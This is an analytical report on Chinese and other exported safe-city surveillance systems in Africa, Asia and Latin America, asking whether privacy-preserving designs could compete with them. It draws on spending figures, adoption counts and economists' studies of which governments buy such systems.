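# Whether privacy-preserving design can compete with exported surveillance AI in developing states

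## What is being sold, and what would a privacy-preserving rival be?

A safe city system is a police-run network of cameras, recognition software and a command centre, which a supplier sells as one package to reduce crime. The broader term "smart city" also covers traffic lights, waste, water and other services, and sellers use the two terms loosely. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have been buying safe city systems for more than a decade, mostly from Chinese firms and often with Chinese state loans. Eleven African countries have spent at least $2 billion on them, according to the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, cited in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). In Vietnam, Hanoi police announced in June 2026 that they would add 2,460 AI cameras for public security and traffic management, according to Tuoi Tre News'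 *Hanoi police to deploy 2,460 AI cameras to boost security* (2026).

Surveillance AI is software that identifies or tracks people or vehicles from sensor data. Critics object that it lets a government follow its opponents, and some hope for a rival product that would help with crime or congestion without giving governments that power. Judging whether that hope is realistic requires knowing what the existing product does.

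### One face, from the street to the archive

*Safe City Solution*, a sales brochure from about 2018, describes the surveillance system sold by Hikvision, a Hangzhou firm that calls itself the world's leading supplier of video surveillance. The equipment comes in three layers: devices in the street, a network, and a control centre. A conventional camera sends its whole video stream over the network to servers with many graphics chips, which search it for faces. A "face capture" camera detects faces itself and sends pictures of them over the network.

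Software then converts the woman's face into a list of numbers, the biometric template. *Live facial recognition*, an introduction from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes this as measuring features such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the jawline. This is a simplification, because in current systems a neural network has learned from large sets of faces which measurements separate one person from another, and few of them match a feature that has a name. Police search the templates, not the pictures, and each template works only with the algorithm that made it. The College of Policing notes that a force that changes its algorithm must therefore make new templates from the original images. This gives any operator (the body that runs the system, usually the police or an interior ministry) a practical reason to keep the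 images.

The system then compares the woman's template, *x*, with a watchlist of stored face templates, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ. It computes a similarity score *s*(*x*, *w*ᵢ) for every entry and raises an alert if the highest score reaches a threshold *t*. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. Even a small error rate can produce many false alerts in a city. If one in every thousand people who are not on the watchlist sets off an alert, a network that scans 200,000 such people a day produces 200 false alerts daily. At a fixed threshold, a longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each person is compared with more faces.

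This arithmetic is the same for a murder suspect and a journalist. The system searches for whoever people put on the list. In Britain the list can include custody photographs, pictures from open sources and images from other public bodies, according to Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes police use of the technology.

An alert appears in the command centre, where staff have live video, a map and a wall of screens, and can send out a patrol. In British practice, an officer at this stage compares the two pictures and decides whether they match.

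Facial recognition systems can keep images of people who trigger no alert. Hikvision offers a "search from all captured images", which lets police start with one photograph and look for that person among everyone the cameras have ever stored. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) treats this as a separate practice, called retrospective facial recognition. Live matching finds people who were already wanted when they walked by, while retrospective search can also find people in whom the police had no interest at the time, including everyone who attended a meeting last month. Hikvision also indexes bodies by clothing colour, hat, glasses, backpack and gender, and advertises that it cuts the time needed to search footage from five hours to five seconds.

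Number plates are processed the same way, but they are easier to convert because a plate is already a string of characters. A camera reads the plate, and the software checks it against a list of wanted vehicles and stores the plate, place and time. Hikvision's software also records the vehicle's colour, make and type, and the number of stickers on the windscreen, which helps identify a vehicle with a false plate.

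The system can then join these records. In Hikvision's example, cameras track a suspect's car by photographing its plate as he flees. When he gets out and walks, facial recognition tracks him, and where no camera can see his face, the software follows his build and clothes. In an undated article on its website, Huawei, the telecommunications firm most closely associated with the safe city label, describes future software that would add government data on identity, economic status and "circle of acquaintances" to predict crimes. The article shows how Huawei expected to improve the product, but it isn't evidence that any buyer has such software.

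### Who sells, who pays and who watches

Ghana's purchase of surveillance cameras involved the usual parties: a supplier, a lender, a ministry that signs the contract, an operator that watches the footage, and the people filmed, who do not sign the contract. *Safety and regulating risks* (Roberts, 2023) reports that the government signed a contract with Huawei and Beijing Everyway Traffic & Lighting Technology in 2012 for 800 cameras, and another in 2018 for 8,400 more. The Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, lent most of the money for the second phase, and Barclays Bank of Ghana lent the rest. The package also included 50 number plate readers, a video transmission network, an analysis system, a larger data centre and a backup for it.

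ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei lead the trade in Africa, according to the South China Morning Post. Huawei is formally private, though some accounts call it a state-owned enterprise, and Chinese state banks finance many of its customers. Dahua, a camera maker based in Hangzhou like Hikvision, sells a similar package. Companies outside China sell such products too. Hillman and McCalpin pointed out in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, that many Western countries use similar technology from competing vendors, and that "safe city" covers anything from a command centre to noise detection and the monitoring of social media.

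Cameras are a smaller part of the package than its critics tend to suppose. RTInsights' *Huawei Safe City Platform Aims to Reduce Dubai Crime* lists six components of the platform that Dubai's police chose, and three of them are communications or data infrastructure: a broadband radio system, a wider network and a cloud data centre. A rival offering only a better camera would match just a fraction of the package.

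Chinese officials place much of this trade under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Thibaut (2026), in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, traces the idea to a 2015 document from China's economic planning agency. In 2017 China signed a digital cooperation initiative with six other states, including Laos, Serbia and Saudi Arabia, and in 2019 it began to promote the Digital Silk Road as a programme in its own right. Under American pressure on Huawei, the central government then used the term less, while provinces issued their own plans. Since 2023 Beijing has revived the term, with more emphasis on services, training and AI governance. The programme is less centrally directed than its name suggests. Thibaut describes a loose framework in which firms start and carry out most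 projects, and reports that Alibaba and Tencent relabelled existing investment plans to win political support. China presents the programme as development. *AI, broadband and drones* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, focuses on flood warnings in Ethiopia, crop spraying in South Africa and broadband in a poor district of Nairobi.

### Where data can be held back

Privacy-preserving design means building a system so that it technically cannot collect, link or reveal more personal data than its stated purpose needs. How much data that is depends on the purpose. A system that counts cars doesn't need faces, but one that finds wanted people by their faces has to convert every passing face into a template, at least briefly. The designer can only shorten the time each template is held and discard those that don't match.

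The word "cannot" matters as much. Wood (2026), in *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*, reports that the Dallas police are adding AI cameras that come with facial recognition and have told the public that they do not plan to use it. The police therefore have the capability and are promising not to use it. A privacy-preserving design in the strict sense would have left facial recognition out or put it beyond their reach.

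Every stage of the woman's passage through the system offers a place to intervene, and the interventions differ in who could reverse them.

| Stage | What a designer can change | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fit a sensor too coarse to show a face | Whoever replaces the hardware |
| Processing in or beside the camera (edge processing) | Send out counts or events and discard the video | Whoever can load new software |
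| Picture | Blur faces and plates before storage (anonymisation) | Nobody, if the blur is strong and no original survives |
| Template and watchlist | Make no templates, or delete at once those that match nobody | Whoever controls the settings |
| Storage | Encrypt the footage and erase it after a fixed time | Whoever holds the key and sets the time |
| Later search | Split the key among several holders, a set number of whom must cooperate (a threshold key) | That number of holders, acting together |

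Police already use some of these measures. When British forces use live facial recognition, the software blurs the face of anyone not on the watchlist and immediately deletes that person's biometric data, according to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*.

Edge processing protects the people filmed only if the data that leaves the camera does not identify them. Sellers of surveillance recommend it as well as sellers of privacy. In its article, Huawei calls for recognition inside the camera so that it can identify "everyone captured on video", because a medium-sized Chinese city, it says, produces over 300 petabytes of footage a year, too much for central servers to scan with the methods of the time. Hikvision likewise lists better use of the network among the benefits.

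### Protection from whom

The table's last column points to a distinction central to this subject. Some measures protect the people on film against outsiders, such as hackers, thieves, curious clerks, foreign intelligence services and perhaps the supplier, while others protect them against the operator.

Mauritius shows the difference clearly because its law is good. It has a data protection act that follows the European Union's and a safe city system with 4,000 cameras, some equipped for facial recognition. *Visit to Mauritius* (Brian Nougrères, 2025), a report by the United Nations expert on privacy, lists the safeguards for the footage: only authorised staff may enter the camera room, passwords limit access to recordings, encryption protects them in transit and in storage, an audit trail records who viewed them, and regular audits test the security. These measures protect against unauthorised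 access, but police looking for a particular face are authorised, and the act permits disclosure to law enforcement for preventing and detecting crime. The audit trail comes closest to restraining the police, but only if someone outside the force reads it and can act on what it shows. Brian Nougrères asked for further assessment of facial recognition and a clear legal framework for it.

Governments have reason to pay for protection against outsiders because their own secrets are also at risk. Protection against the system's operator, however, restricts the government that buys it. A seller can therefore truthfully advertise strong encryption on a system that still lets the police trace anyone they like, and a buyer cannot tell from the phrase "privacy by design" which kind of protection is on offer. In Biometric Update's *There's no digital ID without data protection*, Mauritius's data protection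 commissioner warned that digital identity vendors will bring "privacy-by-design systems" to countries that have not first set their own requirements.

### What it would mean to compete

"Compete" can mean at least three things here, and a product might manage one of them and fail at another.

A privacy-preserving system passes the contract test if a government chooses it over the ordinary one at the price and on the terms available. This commercial test matters because a system can't protect anyone unless someone buys it.

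The persistence test is whether a system stays in its protective mode once it is in use. Hong Kong's police launched a camera network called SmartView in 2024 and switched on facial recognition across it on 16 November 2026. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) lists crowd monitoring, plate reading and the tracking of criminal suspects among the uses. The police told Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, that they would keep personal data for six months at most and that officers would review whatever the system flagged. Those limits may well hold, but the operator set them, and a resident who walked past the same cameras in 2025 had no technical assurance of how they would be used in 2026.

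The hardest test to pass is the power test, which is whether the design limits what a ruler can do. A system might protect faces exactly as promised and still serve repression. Hikvision sells software that estimates crowd density from ordinary video and raises an alarm above a set level. It doesn't need to identify anyone, and it would let a police chief see where a protest was forming. Governments also have surveillance tools other than cameras. Roberts and his colleagues studied internet interception, phone interception, social media monitoring and biometric identity systems alongside safe cities, and a government that cannot search faces may turn to phones.

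There are three competing explanations for why governments choose the systems they do, and each implies different prospects for a privacy-preserving rival. The first is that governments choose based on design, so they buy the Chinese package because it is the complete, working product available to them, and would buy a better one. Thibaut's advice to democracies partly fits this view. It calls for open-source blueprints and systems that do not tie the buyer to one maker, though it also insists on funding. If this explanation is right, a rival of equal quality should win contracts at an equal price.

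A second explanation is that Chinese systems sell mainly because of finance and diplomacy. Warner and Ajibade argue in CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* that cheap state loans, subsidised prices and the absence of political conditions make these systems attractive to governments with little to spend. On this view, software design hardly matters, and whether a privacy-preserving system could win would depend on whether a loan came with it.

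The third concerns the buyer's own aims. Jili (2026) argues in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that governments buy surveillance technology in response to crime, terrorism, weak policing and public demand for visible action, and may also use it to monitor protests. Kenya expanded its surveillance after gunmen from the Islamist group Al-Shabaab killed dozens of people at a Nairobi shopping mall in 2013. A government that mainly wants to be seen acting might accept a system that cannot trace individuals, provided the cameras are visible and the command centre opens on time, but one that wants to know who attended a rally would refuse that system even if it were free.

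## How far have Chinese surveillance systems spread?

Published counts of African countries with Chinese surveillance systems range from nine to 26, and worldwide figures also vary with what researchers count. Some include any country where a Chinese firm has a project, even a stalled one, while others include only countries already using a system. The difference matters to sellers of rival products because a city with a working Chinese command centre is harder to sell to than one whose plan never went ahead.

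### The Carnegie index

The best-known count is now seven years old. For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Feldstein (2019) looked for evidence of surveillance AI in 176 countries and found that governments in at least 75 were using it. Chinese companies had supplied the technology in 63 countries, 36 of which had joined the Belt and Road Initiative. Huawei alone had supplied at least 50 countries, while the leading supplier from outside China, the Japanese firm NEC, had supplied 14.

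One full-time researcher and a few volunteers went country by country through news reports, company documents, academic articles and reports by campaign groups, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They accepted blog posts and similar material only when several sources agreed. For each country, they recorded whether the government had a smart city or safe city platform, facial recognition, or "smart policing", meaning software that helps police identify suspects or predict crime. They did not record how much of it there was, so a country with one networked city counts the same as a country with twenty. Feldstein chose this deliberately because he thought too little was known about how governments used the technology for anyone to score them without bias.

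The total depends on how many countries the researcher searches. Five months before the index, Feldstein reported in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that China had exported surveillance AI to at least 54 of 90 countries, which ranged from closed autocracies to flawed democracies. The index covered nearly twice as many countries, including established democracies, some of which were also customers. Marseille began working with ZTE in 2016 on a network of nearly a thousand cameras, and in 2017 Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a demonstration system.

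The number of countries found also depends on how thoroughly the researcher searches. *Freedom on the Net 2018* identified Chinese surveillance AI in 18 of 65 countries. A year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65 and took the increase as a sign of rapid adoption. A more thorough search probably explains a good part of the increase, because some of his sources go back to 2012 and would have described systems that the 2018 survey missed.

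The sharpest criticism of the index came from IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance. Its *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* found that some of the evidence for "AI surveillance" concerned ordinary cameras, including simple models that the Swedish firm Axis had installed in 2009. Feldstein corrected the index when IPVM pointed this out. The critique also found that the index badly understated the presence of Hikvision, which had made AI a standard part of its range and, according to IPVM, was selling it in virtually every country. IPVM attributed Huawei's and IBM's high rankings to their habit of documenting their city projects.

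Feldstein replied that he was interested in government use at scale, and that a thousand facial recognition cameras linked to an operations centre in a capital city are a different matter from a few cameras bought by a police department. That is a fair answer on Hikvision's retail sales, but the count is still biased towards firms that advertise, as he had acknowledged in the paper. Huawei said in 2017 that 40 countries had its smart city technology, and a year later it said 90. The figure of 63 is therefore best read as the number of countries where a diligent reader in 2019 could document a Chinese supplier of government surveillance, though Chinese equipment was certainly present in more.

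*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the number of countries with AI surveillance technology from any supplier to 97 out of 179, but it also added a category, social media monitoring, which was present in 38 countries. The number of countries with safe city or smart city platforms, which the earlier edition also covered, rose only from 56 to 64. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) put the number of countries using Chinese surveillance technology at over 80 and counted 52 democracies among the 97 adopters.

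### Two billion dollars in eleven countries

In March 2026, the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) instead counted spending and cameras. Its report, *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, covers systems that watch public spaces and recognise faces or number plates. Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited it, and the Open Society Foundation paid for it, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Ozibo's *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (2026) gives the figures for each country. The last column below divides spending by the number of cameras.

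| Country | Spending ($ million) | Smart cameras | Dollars per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | no figure | – |
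| Algeria | no figure | 5,000 | – |
| Rwanda | no figure | 849 | – |

The cameras total 35,542, and the listed sums total about $1.93 billion. That is slightly less than the "over $2 billion" in headlines and the $2.1 billion in Ozibo's article, while ADF Magazine, an American military publication, quotes the researchers as saying "nearly $2 billion". These differences are small compared with the spending missing from the total. According to the IDS announcement carried by IPS, the real total must be higher because governments often keep surveillance spending secret, two of the eleven countries had no figures at all, the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete, and the study left out 44 of Africa's 55 countries. The sums cover several years of spending, since the systems have been in place for five to ten years.

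Spending is a poor measure of the extent of surveillance, as the last column shows. Senegal spent almost three times as much as Egypt but has a twelfth as many cameras. Mauritius also ranks far above Egypt in spending but has fewer cameras (4,143). Camera prices do not vary enough to explain these differences. Some of the sums must include radio networks, data centres and command centres, as the packages in Dubai and Ghana did, and Egypt's sum probably covers only part of what it has.

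Reported spending can vary even for a single project. In 2023 Roberts reported that Zambia had spent over $250 million on its safe city, $40 million more than IDS now gives. *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*, a record from AidData, an American research group that tracks Chinese lending, also lists a $78.6 million loan from Citibank's British branch. The two loans total $257 million, which is consistent with Roberts's figure. The lower figure may be the contract price or a more cautious estimate.

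### From nine African countries to 26

The China-Africa Security Radar, a newsletter, gives the highest count for Africa. In March 2026, it counted at least 26 African countries with Chinese systems, nearly half the continent. *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (Shinn, 2026), which summarises the newsletter's article, makes clear that this count includes planned and stalled systems. By then, Guinea had borrowed from a Chinese state bank for a safe city system at 324 sites.

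Lower figures come from narrower scope and from gaps in some of the lists. Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology, which leaves out countries supplied only by ZTE or Hikvision. Hillman and McCalpin's study of Huawei's safe cities found them in twelve African countries, according to China-Global South Project's *Huawei's Surveillance Technology Program "Safe Cities" Now Active in 12 African Countries*. Warner and Ajibade, writing for CSIS, list nine countries that currently use Chinese-backed systems. Their list omits Nigeria and Egypt, where IDS counted a combined 16,000 cameras, so a strict definition cannot be the only reason it is short.

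The named cases together give a firmer minimum of eighteen countries with Chinese surveillance equipment installed. IDS documented it in all eleven countries it covered, and the CSIS list adds Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa. The other two are Cape Verde, which has a working system, and Cameroon, which has had Huawei cameras since 2014. The remaining eight or so countries in the count of 26 may also have systems, or they may only have signed agreements.

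Lists of planned, stalled and working systems are hard to keep up to date. Zambia's home affairs ministry cancelled ZTE's contract in September 2013 after accusations of corruption, including a complaint that other bidders had been cheaper. New financing revived the project in 2016, so a researcher who correctly called it stalled in 2014 would have been wrong to omit it in 2017. A count of countries also doesn't show how large each system is or how much of it is only planned. Cameroon's government began with 70 cameras in six localities and, by some accounts that the China-Global South Project cites, hopes for 24,000 nationwide.

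### Asia, Latin America, the Gulf and the Balkans

The newest and most detailed figures are African, but the 2019 index suggests that most of the cameras are elsewhere. Feldstein found the strongest adoption in East Asia and the Pacific and in the Middle East and North Africa, with sizable numbers in the Americas and in South and Central Asia. Sub-Saharan Africa came last, with fewer than a quarter of its countries adopting the technology. He expected Chinese sales to raise that share, and they evidently have, but the other regions started well ahead.

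The evidence for those regions is mostly older and consists of single cases. Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, more than the IDS table lists for any whole country except Nigeria. Huawei's contract for Belgrade, Serbia, provided for 1,000 cameras at 800 locations, with face and number-plate recognition. Malaysian security forces arranged to equip officers with body cameras that use facial recognition from Yitu, a Chinese AI firm. In Feldstein's view, soft loans opened a market that might not otherwise have existed in countries such as Laos, Mongolia and Uzbekistan. The Hanoi police's June 2026 plan shows that demand in Asia has continued.

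Latin America is the least well documented of these regions. According to Feldstein, Venezuela bought Chinese systems and could not otherwise have obtained the technology. IPVM's corrections mention two cases with other suppliers. In Argentina, Axis supplied plain cameras in 2013 and another company added the license plate recognition. AxxonSoft, a firm with a strong position in Russia, had a large project at Mexico's main airport.

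Thailand shows why the label "smart city" is not reliable evidence of surveillance AI. An official at the interior ministry told Feldstein that China had not offered the country any AI and that Thais had to ask for it. A minister had boasted of a smart city on the island of Phuket, but according to Somkiat Tangkitvanich, a Thai technology expert, it consisted of free Wi-Fi and internet for tourists.

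### Suppliers from other countries

In the 2019 index, American firms also supplied surveillance AI in 32 countries, with IBM in eleven, Palantir in nine and Cisco in six. French, German, Israeli and Japanese companies were significant exporters too. Only 75 countries had the technology, and Chinese firms were present in 63 of them, so at least 20 countries must have had both Chinese and American suppliers.

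Saudi Arabia is the clearest example of a government that buys from suppliers in several countries. Huawei had contracts to build safe cities there, NEC provided facial recognition cameras, the British arms manufacturer BAE sold mass surveillance systems that could intercept internet traffic, and Google and Microsoft ran cloud servers. Feldstein found that most governments, especially those with ample resources, avoid depending on a single country or firm. A single project can also mix suppliers. According to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), a typical Chinese package in Africa might combine cameras from Hikvision with a command centre from Huawei or ZTE.

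Chinese companies, however, have a large lead in the African street-camera market. They supplied all eleven countries that IDS studied. South Korean and Russian companies each supplied three, companies from the United Arab Emirates supplied two, and the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan each had suppliers in one. Chinese firms and lenders account for the vast majority of the products, according to IDS.

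When other kinds of surveillance are included, many of the suppliers are outside China. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) found that companies in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Israel and China sold surveillance technology to Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. The $1 billion is annual spending by these five countries on phone interception and other tools as well as street cameras. It can't be compared with the 2026 figure of $2 billion, which is a running total for cameras in eleven countries. The $1 billion figure also can't be used to calculate market shares, because the research documented the main companies and countries and did not try to list every contract (Roberts, 2023, *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa*). Outside Africa, the Canadian firm Sandvine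 sold Pakistan an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic. European and American companies have also exported surveillance AI to China, including to an entity in Xinjiang, where the Chinese state has used such tools most heavily against a minority.

Buying from a supplier in a democracy therefore does not guarantee a privacy-preserving product. A facial recognition camera from NEC compares passers-by with a watchlist, just as one from Hikvision does. The Saudi pattern is mildly encouraging for a firm that wants to sell a more private alternative, because a government that already buys from five suppliers might buy a component from a sixth. Governments that depend on a single Chinese loan for the whole package have less room to do so.

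### Whether the cameras work, and who watches

All these figures measure acquisition, even those from the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who get a finer measure by counting individual deals instead of countries. It is much harder to find out what the police do with the equipment afterwards.

The IDS figure of 2,000 cameras in Kenya may well be the size of Huawei's original Nairobi installation, carried forward for a decade. Huawei's own account of that project, which was running when Pope Francis visited in 2015, lists 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems, also a total of 2,000. If so, the figure does not reflect any cameras that have since failed or any that Kenya has added.

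Recognition is even harder to verify from outside, because a camera that can identify faces looks the same whether or not the software is running. Feldstein admitted that he often could not tell "whether AI use is more speculative than real". The IDS table has the same weakness, since it classifies a camera as a "smart camera" based on its capabilities rather than its use. All 35,542 cameras could be part of a recognition system, but the number that actually feed one is unknown. Hidden systems cause an error in the other direction, because the count leaves them out.

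More detailed records are possible, as AidData's entry for Cape Verde shows. According to that entry, the command centre opened on 24 July 2018, the national police maintain the system, and 32 officers staff it day and night in six-hour shifts. At most about eight officers can therefore be watching at once. This staffing level is a better guide to what the system can do than its price, because eight officers depend on software to pick out anything they are not already looking at. The entry does not include whose faces are on the watchlist.

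### Purchases still undecided

Governments have continued to announce plans since September 2026, but not every plan can be counted as a Chinese sale. Whitehead (2026), in *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre*, reported on 28 September that the country's communications regulator had recommended AI cameras across Blantyre after discussions with the city assembly. There is no sale yet to attribute to any supplier.

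South Africa's plan is further along. The state's information technology agency has invited bids to equip the national police with facial recognition on body cameras. The tender documents set no quantities, and no law governs the technology's use, according to *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition* (van Rooyen, 2026). *South Africa seeks facial recognition for police body, dashboard cameras* (Burt, 2026) reports that the agency was still looking for a supplier in mid-September. Cape Town is expanding its own camera network, which has cost many millions of rand, and Adams (2026) complains in *Watching the watchers* that the network's safeguards are vague.

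South Africa is already on the CSIS list of countries with Chinese-backed systems, but that does not mean a Chinese supplier will win the police tender. A privacy-preserving bidder would also have to start with an open tender like this one, and the South African police have specifically asked for facial recognition.

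## Which governments buy, and does Chinese aid explain it?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023, revised April 2025), uses a large collection of deals to test whether Chinese money or rulers' desire to control their opponents explains who buys surveillance AI. It finds that China's sales lean toward autocracies and weak democracies, that these governments buy somewhat more in years of unrest, and that Chinese aid does not predict who buys. Two political scientists using other data found the opposite on both aid and regime type. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as a purchase.

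### 1,636 deals

Beraja and colleagues began with the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 index, which lists 1,300 items on 75 importing countries. A program downloaded each text, language software identified the exporter, the importer, the company and the year, and a research assistant checked the result. Only 313 of the 1,300 items described a deal. The team then searched the website and press coverage of every firm in the index, which gave another 15,351 texts, and repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. To check how much the software missed, they read 206 rejected texts about Google and found two deals.

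The final collection has 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Chinese firms made the most deals, with 250 (15%), followed by American firms with 215. Chinese firms had sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, to which most of the analysis is limited, and American firms to 57. This wide spread makes China's 15% share easier to reconcile with Feldstein's finding of Chinese suppliers in 63 of 75 countries.

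The definition of a deal is broad and includes sales between firms, on the grounds that many of these are subcontracts for a government. One entry is a security system that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. Another is an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets, which sounds more like software for investigators than a camera network. Each counts as one deal, the same as a system covering a whole capital. When the team kept only "smart city" deals, China still led with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

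Contract values could show which deals matter most, but the team found them for only about 5% of the deals, or roughly 80 contracts. Perhaps a dozen of those are Chinese, if Chinese firms disclose prices as often as others. The median was $22.5 million for Chinese contracts and $21.5 million for the rest, which suggests that Chinese firms do not win mainly small jobs or mainly huge ones. The medians do not show whether Chinese systems are cheap, because nobody recorded how many cameras each contract covered.

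### The tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies

Autocracies and weak democracies, defined here as countries that score below 7 on the Polity scale (−10 to 10), make up 52 of the 100 largest economies. On average, each had 8.5 deals with foreign suppliers, including 2.2 with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones. Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals, including 1.6 with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones. China's share was about a quarter in the first group and less than a tenth in the second.

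China might simply sell more of everything to such countries. To check, Beraja and colleagues recorded for each importing country *j* and each technology *s* whether China had sold any of it there, and fitted this equation:

*trade*ⱼₛ = β₀ + β₁*L*ⱼ + β₂*A*ₛ + β₃*L*ⱼ*A*ₛ + controls + error

*L* is 1 for an autocracy or weak democracy and 0 for a mature democracy. *A* is 1 for surveillance AI and 0 for any other advanced technology. The controls include the size of the importer's economy and its distance from China. The coefficient β₃ is the gap between the two groups of countries in their chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI, minus the same gap for other advanced technologies. If regime type mattered no more for surveillance AI than for other products, β₃ would be about zero.

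China's tilt was 22 percentage points, with a standard error of 10. The standard error measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 2 to 42 points. The estimate for American exports was −1.5 points, with a standard error of 7.7, which shows no detectable tilt in either direction. With both exporters in one equation, China's tilt exceeded America's by 32 points, with a standard error of 10. The difference between the two countries is therefore better established than the size of China's tilt alone.

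The comparison with other technologies adds less than it seems to. The team took those technologies from customs categories, which have no code for AI and include long-established goods such as steam turbines. China sells these goods to both groups of countries about equally, and subtracting the gap of under half a point changes almost nothing.

A bigger problem is that the controls include the total size of the buyer's economy but not its income per head, and autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer. Some of the tilt towards China may therefore come from poorer countries choosing a supplier they can afford, regardless of regime type. The team compared regime type with 167 other national characteristics and found it among the strongest predictors of buying from China, along with a large labour force and high energy production. But they entered these characteristics one at a time,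 so the comparison cannot separate the effect of autocracy from that of poverty.

American restraint did not create the difference between Chinese and American sales, which was present before any American company in the data announced limits on such sales. Three of the 23 have done so, the first in 2018: Microsoft for police departments, Google for all governments, and IBM according to the type of regime. In deals up to 2017, China's tilt was 17 points (standard error 10), and American sales leaned 23 points toward mature democracies. A second check uses only the deals from Feldstein's bibliography, but its results for China match the pre-2018 results in every digit, so it may not be an independent test.

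Between two-fifths and half of China's surveillance AI deals were with mature democracies. For a seller of privacy-preserving systems, these customers matter more than the tilt toward less democratic governments, because they answer to courts and voters and have already paid for surveillance AI.

### Purchases in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues also looked at when governments buy. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world, and counted 18.4 million events. They compared each autocracy or weak democracy's calmer years with its more turbulent ones, after removing changes common to all countries in a given year.

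A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7.3 percentage point higher chance of buying surveillance AI from China in the same year (standard error 4.1), just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Allowing for a separate long-term trend in each country raised the estimate to 9.4 points (standard error 4.7), which was just significant. The researchers found no such rise among mature democracies or in purchases of other advanced technologies from China.

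In the year after the unrest, there was a dip of 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.3. The team treats the dip as statistically insignificant, but in the simplest version of the analysis it is slightly larger relative to its standard error than the rise is. Some governments may therefore have brought forward a purchase they would have made anyway.

The evidence that this pattern is peculiar to China is weaker. For American surveillance AI, the estimated rise in a year of unrest was 11 points, and 24 with the country trends. Both exceed the Chinese figures, but the standard errors are about 15 points, too large to distinguish the estimates from zero. (The American and Chinese outcomes may also not be on quite the same scale.) So the data do not show whether governments under pressure turn to American suppliers or avoid them. Press coverage may also bias both sets of estimates. The team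 found its deals in company announcements and the press, and GDELT's unrest data also come from the press. If journalists write more about a country in a turbulent year, they will report more protests and perhaps more contracts.

Even a solid link between unrest and purchases would not show why governments buy. The unrest count includes assaults, fights and mass violence as well as protests and milder events such as demands and official investigations. A government that buys cameras after riots may want to find the organisers of a march, catch people who burned shops, or both.

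Purchases of Chinese weapons rose with unrest in much the same way, but Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not. Governments were evidently buying tools of coercion in those years, not just acquiring cameras as part of a general wave of Chinese projects.

### The aid test

Many accounts of the Digital Silk Road assume that Chinese aid helps China's surveillance firms sell abroad. A country that has accepted Chinese roads, power stations and phone networks might find Chinese cameras easier to install, or harder to refuse. Beraja and colleagues tested this by adding each country's total Chinese aid to their equation.

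The overall volume of Chinese aid does not explain why autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. The tilt toward these governments barely changed when aid was taken into account, from 22.2 percentage points to 21.8. One standard deviation more aid was associated with a change of 0.4 points (standard error 4.9) in the chance of buying, beyond any link between aid and China's other exports.

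The estimate is still too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, since it is compatible with anything from a drop of about 9 points to a rise of about 10. The team also tried narrower measures of aid, with the following results.

| Measure of Chinese aid | Change in the chance of a purchase (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total aid | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Official development assistance | 4.7 | 4.5 |
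| Direct financing | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Other official flows | −1.2 | 5.0 |

Of the four measures tested, direct financing comes closest to a detectable effect. The effect is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and with four measures, one could easily come this close by chance. Still, if any form of Chinese money does lead to purchases, one would expect it to be direct financing.

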